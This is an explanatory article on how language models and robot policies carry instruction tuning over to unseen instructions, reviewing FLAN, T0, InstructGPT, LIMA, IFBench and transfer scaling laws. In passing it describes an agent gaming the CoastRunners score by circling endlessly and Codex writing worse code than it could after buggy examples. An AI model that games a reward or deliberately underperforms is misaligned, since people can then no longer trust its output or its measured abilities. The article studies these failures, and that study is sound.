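# How language models and robots carry narrow training over to new instructions

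## What it means for training to carry over to a new instruction

Language models and robots learn from a limited set of examples, and people then ask them to do things the examples didn't cover. Transfer is the effect that training on one set of tasks has on performance at others, and it can be good or bad. Heavy extra training on legal contracts may help a model handle an unfamiliar insurance policy, but it may also make the model write birthday cards in legal language. Researchers study transfer both in models that answer in text and in robots that act on spoken or written commands. The two fields now share most of their vocabulary because engineers build many robot controllers on top of models of language and images.

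### How the systems learn

A neural network computes its output through a very large number of connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the example's target output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers do this in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data, with billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio processed over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With text, the model usually learns to predict the next word, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In instruction tuning, that dataset consists of instructions paired with good responses.

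In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces an answer or an action and receives a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers or actions more likely. The reward can come from people who compare outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In both cases, the reward is based on the result and doesn't specify how the model should reach it.

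Roboticists call the trained system a policy. It is a function that takes an observation o and a language instruction l and gives the probability of each possible next action a, written π(a | o, l). For a kitchen robot, the observation is a set of camera images and the action is a small movement of the arm. A language model fits the same scheme if we treat the text so far as the observation and the next fragment of text as the action. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained model of images and text.

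A deployed language model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from its input, which is called in-context learning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as a kind of pattern completion. If the input gives a few English words with their French equivalents and then one more English word, the likely continuation is the French equivalent of that word. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured how much such examples help GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On two question-answering tests, GPT-3 showed most of its ability with an instruction alone. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, it scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the corresponding scores were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%.

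A model is used zero-shot when it attempts a task from the instruction alone. In the strict sense, the term also requires that the model had no training on the task, which is very hard to check when the training data cover much of the web. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task when prompted or recognises one from its training. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence on transfer.

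A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in, such as a new kitchen, new slang or a new invoice layout. A model can do almost perfectly on data that resemble its training data and badly after a shift, because it may have relied on something that happened to stay constant in training. If the plate in every demonstration was white, a robot that learned to go to the white object would do as well in training as one that learned to go to the plate. Brown and colleagues warned that the potential for such mistakes grows as models become more powerful and their training data narrower.

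### From the next task to any task

Transfer became routine in computer vision in the 2010s. A group that wanted to classify photographs of leaves, for example, would take a network that others had pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tune it on leaves. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) studied which parts of such a network carried over. The first layer tended to learn detectors for edges and blobs of colour whatever the dataset, while later layers were more specific to the task. Reusing features helped less the more the new task differed from the old one, but even features from a distant task could work better than starting from random weights.

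*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar path for text. Word embeddings came first, giving each word one fixed list of numbers that many programs could share. Around 2018, models such as ELMo and GPT began to represent a word in its context, and BERT learned by guessing missing words in sentences. Because these models trained on raw text, they avoided the cost of labelling that limited pretraining on photographs.

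Models were still trained for one task at a time. Someone who wanted a model to detect angry customer emails needed a dataset of angry and calm emails, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and then needed another dataset for the next task. So a team had to decide which task came next. But it could estimate fairly reliably how well the model would work by testing it on emails held back from training. The estimate held at least until customers changed how they wrote.

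With GPT-3, a user could type a description of a task and get a passable attempt. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had specifically trained for this ability or anticipated it. Fine-tuning on human feedback later improved zero-shot performance in particular. The user now chooses the task after training has ended, and the developer may never learn what it was. A held-back set of examples cannot represent requests that nobody has thought of yet, so developers need to know which kinds of training help a model follow untried instructions well.

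Robotics has been slower to make this move. *π0.7*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), reports that earlier VLAs often struggled to perform even the instructions in their own training data without further fine-tuning for each task, and that its new model goes well beyond this. Language models have uneven abilities too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these abilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks, so success on one instruction doesn't reliably predict success on another that looks easier.

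### How new is a new instruction?

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations of "put the carrot on the plate" and, separately, of taking things out of drawers, and a language model that works as an office assistant has been fine-tuned on "summarise these meeting minutes in one paragraph" and, separately, on translating emails into German. A new instruction can differ from the training in several ways.

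| What is new | Household robot | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Put the orange vegetable on the dish" | "Give me the gist of this meeting, one paragraph" |
| Object or topic | "Put the courgette on the plate" | The same request, for a meeting about a patent dispute |
| Combination of known skills | "Take the carrot out of the drawer and put it on the plate" | "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph, in German" |
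| Task | "Peel the carrot" | "List the decisions here that contradict last month's budget" |
| Embodiment or domain | The original instruction, on a robot with a different arm and gripper | The original request, for a nurses' handover at a hospital |

The carrot example comes from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which sorts changes to a task by what they affect: the images the robot receives, the words of the instruction, the movements that success requires, or some mixture of these. This scheme shows why the wording of an instruction isn't enough to judge how new a task is. Changing "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot" alters only the words. Changing "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle" also alters one word, but the robot then needs a different movement. If somebody moves the carrot to the far side of the sink, the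 instruction stays the same, but the arm has to take a path that the demonstrations may not contain.

The rows of the table are also not in order of difficulty. In 885 trials on a real robot, Gao and colleagues tested three open-source VLAs on variations of simple kitchen tasks. The models mostly performed poorly when only the wording changed, even though each contained a language model trained on internet-scale data. They generally handled changes of appearance, such as a differently coloured sink, better than changes that called for new movements. In a second set of trials, a proprietary Google DeepMind model coped with instructions in another language, while the models it was compared with failed almost completely. These results are for particular models of 2024 and 2025, but they show that the changes in the top row of the table aren't always easy for a model to handle.

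An instruction is new only relative to the training data. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, argue that "unseen" is too vague, since a new kitchen might differ from the old ones in its layout or only in the colour of its worktop. They propose comparing each test with the demonstrations in the training data. A test is in-distribution if at least one demonstration matches both the look of the scene and the movements required. It calls for visual generalisation if some demonstration has the right movements in a scene that looks different, and for behavioural generalisation if no demonstration has the right movements. This is a clear improvement on "unseen", but it requires access to the training data, which many developers keep private.

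Their definitions exclude changes that affect only the wording, partly on the grounds that language models alone can handle those more easily. This is slightly at odds with the 885 trials. The two are consistent if a separate language model first turns the user's phrase into one the robot can already follow, because then the robot never receives the new wording.

Other researchers categorise generalisation differently. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses four categories (visual, instruction, action and task) and puts typos, paraphrases and foreign languages together under "instruction". For language models, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) finds six types in the literature and treats generalisation across languages as a separate type. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a system "generalises to new instructions" unless they also know what the testers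 changed.

### Can it, does it listen, and is that what the person meant?

When someone tells a system to "put the carrot on the plate" and the carrot ends up there, the outcome can be judged by three separate questions. The first is competence, or whether the system can do the task at all. The second is responsiveness, or whether the instruction controls what the system does. The third is whether the result matches the person's intent, which is what they want done, including any limits they left unstated.

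Ordinary robot tests tend not to distinguish these. In the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, a task consists of a range of starting situations, an instruction, and a success function that marks each run 1 or 0. The success function depends only on the states of the world and the robot's actions during the run, so a robot that guessed the task from the look of the table gets the same 1 as a robot that used the words. Testing responsiveness requires holding the scene fixed, changing the instruction, and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes to match.

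*LangForce* (2026) describes a robot policy trained with the instructions blanked out, so that it had only camera images to go on. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions. The training and test scenes were so alike that the images mostly gave away the task. This shows that a policy could do nearly as well without language. It doesn't show that the policy with instructions ignored them, but we can't tell from its score alone whether it used them.

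A robot may also respond to only part of an instruction, picking the right task but ignoring how the person wants it done. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions that name a task, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from those that say how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". When they gave existing VLAs corrections that specified a direction, the arm moved the right way in about 53% of episodes, compared with 50% by chance.

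A robot can also fail in the opposite way, by reaching for the right object and then dropping it. A single success rate would mix errors of understanding with failed grasps, so *APT* (2026), which presents a training method for VLAs, reports how often a policy follows the instruction separately from how often the physical action succeeds. On one set of pick-and-place tests, its policy followed the instruction 82% of the time, compared with 62% for an earlier VLA.

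A system can be competent and responsive and still miss the intent. An assistant asked for a shorter version of a report may delete the last three pages, which follows the instruction but isn't what the user wanted. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses this as excessive literalism, using the old example of King Midas and a case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent trained to maximise its score in the game went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. The score was a stand-in for what its designers wanted. In a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

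One early experiment tried to measure ability and intent separately. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that completes computer programs. The evaluators gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one, and in some runs each of the three solutions had a subtle bug. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after clean ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since the clean runs showed that Codex could do better, the evaluators concluded that it wrote worse code because it was continuing the text in the style it found, not because it lacked ability.

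One objection is that the buggy examples may have confused the model, leaving it unable to write good code at that moment. The evaluators thought this unlikely because the GitHub training data contain plenty of similar bugs. Their argument is weaker on another point, because their definition also requires the model to be able to tell when the user wants correct code, and they assumed this ability without testing it. The experiment provides good evidence that a model can write worse code than it is able to, but less complete evidence about why.

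Even a cooperative and able system may not have enough information to know what a person wants. Brown and colleagues give the example "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves unclear whether to include both men and women, whether to include past records or only current ones, and what the columns should be. A human assistant would have to guess too. People can also intend something foolish or harmful. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* treats that as a separate problem from the gap between instruction and intention, and a model that carries out a foolish request as the person meant it has still matched their intent.

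## How training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others

After pretraining, a language model continues text. Given "Translate this sentence into French", it may well produce four more translation exercises, because web pages that contain one exercise often contain others. Instruction tuning gets the model to answer instead, even when the tuning data didn't include that instruction. Researchers still disagree about how much of this ability comes from the tuning and how much the model already had.

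### Turning tasks into instructions

In 2021 the easiest way to get instructions with responses was to convert the many datasets that researchers had already built for single tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each, a template being an instruction with gaps to fill from the data. For example, a template could turn the translation pair "The dog runs" and "Le chien court" into a request to translate "The dog runs" into French, with the French sentence as the response. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative also produced requests to write a review. When the answer had to be one of a few labels, the instruction ended with a list of them, because a model answering in free text can say "yes" in many ways.

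The model then learns to predict the response one token at a time, a token being a short fragment of text. Write x for the instruction together with its input, y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the response, and θ for the model's weights. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

Suppose the response has three tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is −log(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = −log 0.36, or about 1.02 with natural logarithms, and it approaches zero as the three probabilities approach 1. The instruction affects these probabilities because the model receives it as input, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the response. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, likewise trained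 their model T0 to predict only the target text, not the input.

This loss measures only how well the model predicts the responses, so a model can lower it while ignoring most of the instruction. If every training example containing the word "review" has "positive" or "negative" as its answer, the model can learn to react to that one word. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in training but fails once conditions change, is called a shortcut. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Task Knowledge Injection via Interpolations and Reinstatement for Large Language Model Generalization*, attribute failures on unseen tasks to such shortcuts, and think these shortcuts arise when a model trains on only a few wordings of a task. Because a low training loss can't show that a model follows instructions, researchers have to test it on tasks that the tuning left out.

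A test of whether a model can follow new instructions should use tasks that differ in kind from those it was tuned on. If a model was tuned to classify film reviews, testing it on new film reviews would show only whether it can classify film reviews. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. One cluster was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To test a model on inference, they removed all the inference datasets from its tuning data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other. They therefore had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested.

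The rule strictly keeps the test task out of instruction tuning, but the model may still have learned the task in pretraining, as GPT-3 may have. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the same material one would use to train a model on trivia. Wei and colleagues searched their pretraining text for test examples and found a lot of overlap, although the model didn't do systematically worse on the examples that didn't overlap. "Unseen" in these experiments therefore means unseen during instruction tuning.

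### What the held-out tests found

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used models that are weak by current standards, but the researchers published the lists of training tasks, so we know which tasks were new to the models.

Wei and colleagues tuned a pretrained Google model with 137 billion weights and called the result FLAN. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets from task clusters held out of its tuning, using the best of its templates. Adding clusters to the tuning raised scores on other clusters, except that the sentiment cluster added almost nothing. Scores were still rising at seven clusters, the most the team tried in this comparison.

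To test whether the wording of the instructions mattered or only the practice on many tasks, Wei and colleagues tuned two more versions of the model. One received only inputs and outputs, such as the English sentence and its French translation. The other also received the name of the task and dataset before each input. The table gives the average scores on four held-out clusters (higher is better).

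| Format in tuning | Format in the test | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Task name | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Task name | Task name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

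The second row is a slightly unfair comparison, because that model was not given instructions of this kind until the test. The last row avoids this by using the same format throughout, and the average is still eight points below FLAN's. The task-name model did better on inference, but largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples. So the instructions contributed something beyond practice on many tasks, probably because the name of an unfamiliar dataset carries little information, while an English sentence is made of words that the model has processed in thousands of other contexts.

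FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven tasks phrased as unfinished sentences or paragraphs. Pretraining had already prepared the model to complete sentences, so instructions added nothing. Instruction tuning also lowered scores on held-out tasks in models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that a small model may use up its capacity on the training tasks, leaving too little for new ones.

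T0 is evidence against a general rule about size. It has 11 billion weights, and it matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from held-out tasks. A version with 3 billion weights also gained from the tuning. Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for why their results differed from FLAN's. Their model had been pretrained to fill in missing text as well as continue it, and their prompts were more varied, because 36 contributors had written them with few restrictions on style. One prompt is written as if by an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged.

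They also tested whether this variety helped. When they used an average of 5.7 wordings per dataset instead of one, the median score rose on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, and the gap between good and bad wordings narrowed on 7. Wei and colleagues had found that the number of templates made almost no difference for FLAN. The two models differ in architecture, pretraining and prompts, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these was responsible. But it suggests that FLAN's trouble at small sizes came from how that model was built and trained, and that small models can benefit from training on instructions.

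### More tasks or more examples?

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting new tasks and collecting more examples of the tasks it has. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. With the help of 88 contributors, they assembled 1,616 tasks, each with a definition averaging 57 words and a few worked examples. They trained models on up to 757 tasks and tested them on 119 others in English. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the text of a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

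Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by a roughly constant amount. Adding more examples of the same tasks stopped helping after 64 per task. With 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples, or about 1% of the 5 million in the collection. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. A smaller model tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 48.4 scored by a 3-billion-weight model tuned on 128 tasks.

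The largest English version of Tk-Instruct has 11 billion weights and scored 62.0 on the unseen tasks. GPT-3 scored 45.0 and OpenAI's InstructGPT 52.1, though both are about 16 times larger. A model trained directly on a thousand examples of each test task reached 74.3, so following a good instruction still worked less well than training on the task itself. Each prompt included two worked examples as well as the definition, so these tests weren't zero-shot.

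T0 scored only 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of a comparable untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions looked too different from the prompts T0 had learned from. If they're right, T0 could carry its training over to new tasks only when the instructions were in a familiar style. They saw the same thing in a smaller experiment. A model tuned on two worked examples per task, with no definition, scored 49.3 when tested with two examples but 22.4 when tested with only a definition. A model tuned on both definitions and examples coped much better with either one alone.

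The choice of score matters here too. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an already instruction-tuned model from Meta, on 700 tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Its ROUGE-L score on held-out tasks rose from 17.3 to 48.0. Part of this gain probably comes from format. ROUGE-L measures how much text a response shares with a reference answer, so a correct one-word answer wrapped in two polite sentences scores low. Fine-tuning on terse answers removes the extra text, which raises the score even if the model is no better at the task.

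### What people ask for in practice

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) distinguishes between generalisation to unseen tasks, which FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct aimed at, and generalisation to unseen instructions, where the training data have no clear boundaries between tasks. InstructGPT is an example of the second kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they built it from GPT-3, using prompts written by OpenAI's customers and by contractors. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good responses that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning.

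The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two academic collections, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to those versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons. The academic collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This mismatch is a fair criticism of the academic collections, but InstructGPT also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts.

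Over 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, and very little of it concerned computer code. The model still summarised code and answered questions about it on request, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that it had generalised the notion of following instructions. They checked a selection of outputs informally and didn't measure a success rate, so we don't know how often it works. They also note that GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting. This suggests that fine-tuning let the model use an existing ability in response to a plain request.

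### Does the tuning teach anything new?

Some researchers think this is true of instruction tuning in general. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call their version the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for tuning. They collected 1,000 examples, with varied prompts but responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, and set aside another 300 prompts for testing. Human judges rated the tuned model's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024).

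A thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so nearly everything the model knew must have come from pretraining. The experiment is weaker evidence about where the model learned to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose varied prompts, and a thousand of them might be enough to teach instruction-following as a general skill. If so, the result is as consistent with the model learning that skill from the examples as from pretraining.

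Hewitt and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by leaving out the instructions. In what they call response tuning, the model is trained only on good responses, without the requests they answer, so x drops out of the loss given earlier. The tuned model still follows instructions. Since the tuning contained no information about which responses suit which instructions, the model must have learned this in pretraining.

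They then tried single-task fine-tuning, which uses even less suitable training data. The model learns one narrow task, such as writing poems or recipes from a title or solving school maths problems. It still followed other kinds of instructions, although one might expect it to treat every request as a maths problem or produce rubbish. Narrow tuning can also spread harmful behaviour, which a later section covers.

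These results are the strongest evidence for the view that tuning brings out existing abilities. They show that a pretrained model already connects requests with suitable answers to some extent, but training on real instructions might still improve that connection. For example, a model could handle "suggest a name for my cat" after response tuning and still fail a request with four conditions.

Large differences in training data may explain why Hewitt and colleagues' results seem to contradict the FLAN table, where leaving out the instructions lowered performance by 18 points. Without instructions, the FLAN data consisted of bare inputs and short academic answers, so the model had to guess the task from the input. That may have trained it to disregard later instructions. Response tuning used the kind of replies people want from an assistant and gave the model no inputs to guess from.

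FLAN's detailed scores support both views, depending on the task. On translation from English into French, the untuned model scored 11.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and 31.5 with five examples in the prompt. FLAN, whose tuning had included no translation, scored 32.9 from an instruction alone, so the examples produced almost all of this gain without changing the model's weights. On the first part of ANLI, a difficult set of inference problems where guessing gets 33.3%, examples did not help the untuned model, which scored 39.6% without them and 39.0% with five. FLAN scored 47.7% after tuning on other tasks.

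Perhaps the untuned model had the ability, but five examples were a poor way to elicit it. Wei and colleagues also tried a more powerful method, prompt tuning, which puts a short series of numbers before the input and trains only those numbers, leaving the model unchanged. They applied it to a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even with the full training set, the untuned model scored only 54.9%, close to guessing. FLAN scored 74.0%, although its instruction tuning had included no tasks of that type. A difference that large is hard to attribute to format. A defender of the superficial view could still argue that instruction tuning only made the model easier to steer, and no result in the paper rules this out.

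That reply shows how much of the dispute depends on definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that its supporters rely on different kinds of evidence. Some cite how few examples the tuning needs, others how few weights it has to change, and others how much a good prompt can do without tuning. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues more modestly that such findings show that superficial methods work to a certain degree, but not how much of the tuning's effect is superficial.

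### Following rules that mean nothing

It is very hard to test a model's responsiveness to ordinary instructions separately from its competence. *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025) avoids this problem by modelling instruction-following on a simple system for rewriting strings of letters.

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) describes a test of whether a model can follow instructions it wasn't trained on. Each instruction is a rule, such as ab → c, which tells the model to replace the leftmost "ab" in a string with "c", so "dabab" becomes "dcab". In a harder version, the model must also recognise when a rule doesn't apply and return the string unchanged. New instructions are easy to make because any pair of letter sequences will do, and knowledge of the world doesn't help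 the model follow them.

Such simple rules can express any computation. A list of them, applied in order until none fits or a special rule ends the process, is called a Markov algorithm. For example, the single rule ab → ba sorts the letters of "aab" by turning it into "aba" and then "baa", where it stops because no "ab" is left. *Only-IF* (2024) uses the same system and describes how extra symbols make it possible to build complicated programs from these steps. A model that could apply any rule it was given could in principle run any program, one step at a time.

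Zhang and colleagues found that models could follow instructions with unfamiliar meanings only when the training instructions varied enough in meaning. More data of the same kind did not make up for a lack of variety. We would expect this if tuning teaches a skill. A model trained on a few similar rules can succeed with shortcuts specific to those rules, but as the rules become more varied, the shortcuts stop working and the model has to read each rule.

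They report similar effects outside the letter experiments. Specialist models did better when trained on a balanced mixture of tasks from inside and outside their specialty than when simply given more tasks from inside it. For general models, covering more domains helped more than having less data for each one hurt, whatever the total amount of data.

The letter experiments are convincing about cause because the experimenters controlled what the training contained, but they are less convincing about assistants. Pretraining exposes a large language model to many kinds of requests, recipes, exam questions and manuals, which may already provide the variety that a narrow set of letter rules lacks. Both sides' experiments could therefore be sound. The web has many examples of the kind of requests Hewitt and colleagues tested, which resemble those people write to one another, but not of the arbitrary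 rules Zhang and colleagues tested. The less an instruction resembles anything in the pretraining text, the more a model plausibly learns from tuning, though none of these studies varied that resemblance directly.

Training on a greater variety of tasks can also hurt performance. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, compared 51 mixtures of programming, maths, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. With small datasets, mixtures of one or two tasks worked best, and mixtures of three did better only with more data. Programming and maths helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. These results are in some tension with the claim that variety helps regardless of the amount of training data. However, five tasks is a very narrow range, and a mixture that works poorly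 for its own tasks could still prepare a model well for unfamiliar ones.

### How much fine-tuning data is pretraining worth?

The benefit of pretraining can also be measured by how much extra data a model would need without it. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained models of many sizes on the same limited dataset, some from scratch and some after pretraining on a large body of text. As model size increased, the models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving because they had too little data, while the pretrained models kept improving, but more slowly.

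For each pretrained model, they worked out how much data a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The part of this that the fine-tuning data doesn't account for is the effective data transferred. When fine-tuning data are scarce, it follows a power law:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, both in the same unit, such as tokens. N is the number of weights in the model. The constant k and the exponents α and β come from fitting the formula to measurements and differ between pairs of datasets. Hernandez and colleagues believe the exponents measure how general the model is and how close the pretraining data are to the new data. This closeness depends on direction, so pretraining on text may help a model learn code more than pretraining on code helps it learn text.

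To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a model fine-tuned on 1 million tokens does as well as one trained from scratch on 100 million. Then D_T is 99 million, and pretraining has made the fine-tuning data as useful as 100 times as much data would be without pretraining. Suppose also that α is 0.2 and β is 0.4.

- With ten times as much fine-tuning data, D_T grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, to 157 million. The total is now worth 167 million tokens, but the team had to collect 10 million of them, so the multiplier has fallen from 100 to about 17.
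- With a model ten times larger and the original 1 million tokens, D_T grows by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.51, to 249 million. The multiplier rises to about 250.

With these exponents, pretraining helps most when the model is large and there is very little data, as is usual in instruction tuning. This fits LIMA's thousand examples rather well. But Hernandez and colleagues didn't study instructions. The formula describes loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text of the new kind, and a model can get much better at that without becoming any more likely to follow instructions.

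The form of the law is also uncertain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion weights. The term A · p^(−α) shrinks as the number of pretraining tokens, p, grows. The transfer gap, G, doesn't depend on p, so it represents a shortfall that more pretraining on the same data would never remove. The paper compares several formulas by how well they predict results outside the range used for fitting, and concludes that no theory yet establishes which form is correct. Such a law's predictions of transfer to a very different kind of data may therefore be unreliable.

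### Unfamiliar kinds of constraint

Apart from the letter experiments, the tests so far measure competence and responsiveness together. Explicit constraints come closer to testing responsiveness alone. Almost any current model can write about lighthouses, so if one fails when asked to do so in under 100 words, without capital letters, and using "harbour" exactly twice, the failure probably has little to do with its ability to write about the topic.

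The standard test of this kind is IFEval, from 2023. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes it as having 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as word counts and required keywords. A short program checks each constraint, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing. Researchers commonly report both the share of individual constraints that the model satisfied and the share of prompts where it satisfied all of them. The second score can be much lower, because a model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies all three in the lighthouse request only 73% of the time.

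A test with only 25 types of constraint is easy to train for. A developer can generate thousands of practice prompts about word counts and capital letters, and reward correct answers using the same kind of program that scores the test. A high score may then mean that the model follows constraints in general, or that it follows only these 25. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduces a second benchmark, IFBench, to find out which. It has 58 types of constraint, chosen to be unfamiliar to the models, and a program again checks each one.

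They found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and struggled with new ones. They also studied when reinforcement learning, with rewards from the checking program, produces a skill that generalises. IFBench remained difficult even after training specifically on following constraints. Training a model to reason can also weaken its attention to such instructions, as the section after next explains. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports scores on both IFEval and IFBench, which is sensible because a method that raises only the IFEval score may have taught only the familiar constraints.

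The IFBench result is some evidence against the view that tuning only brings out abilities a model already has. If pretraining had supplied a general ability to obey stated constraints, practice on 25 types should have been enough to bring it out for the other 58. The result is closer to that of the letter-rewriting experiments, where training on too few kinds of instruction produced a skill limited to those kinds. The parallel isn't exact, since some unfamiliar constraints may just be harder to satisfy. Counting words is difficult for a model that processes text in tokens, so a model that fails to produce a sentence of exactly 17 words may still have interpreted the instruction correctly.

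Both benchmarks include only constraints that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of them contrived, and that many of the constraints people use have no simple check. For example, no short program can check whether an answer follows the instruction "keep it friendly, but make clear that this is the last reminder". FollowBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* also uses, covers constraints of style and situation by having another language model judge the answers. This makes the test more realistic, but the judge can be wrong about whether an answer followed the instruction. In all of these tests, the constraint is written in the prompt, whereas people leave much of what they want from an assistant unstated.

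## Whether language models can combine skills they learned separately

An assistant that can summarise minutes and translate emails into German should be able to summarise minutes in German, even if no training example combined the two tasks. Researchers use the term compositional generalisation for success on new combinations of familiar parts. Developers can't train a model on every combination, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. The debate over whether neural networks can combine what they know is older than language models and began as an argument about the human mind.

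### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can have one thought can also have related ones. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". We would expect this if the mind builds thoughts out of symbols by rules, because the rule that produces the first thought also produces the second. A neural network learns associations instead, and its design allows it to handle one sentence but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were poor models of the mind.

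Their argument is about what a design guarantees. Even if a network became systematic after the right training, they could object that this doesn't explain why people are systematic as a matter of course.

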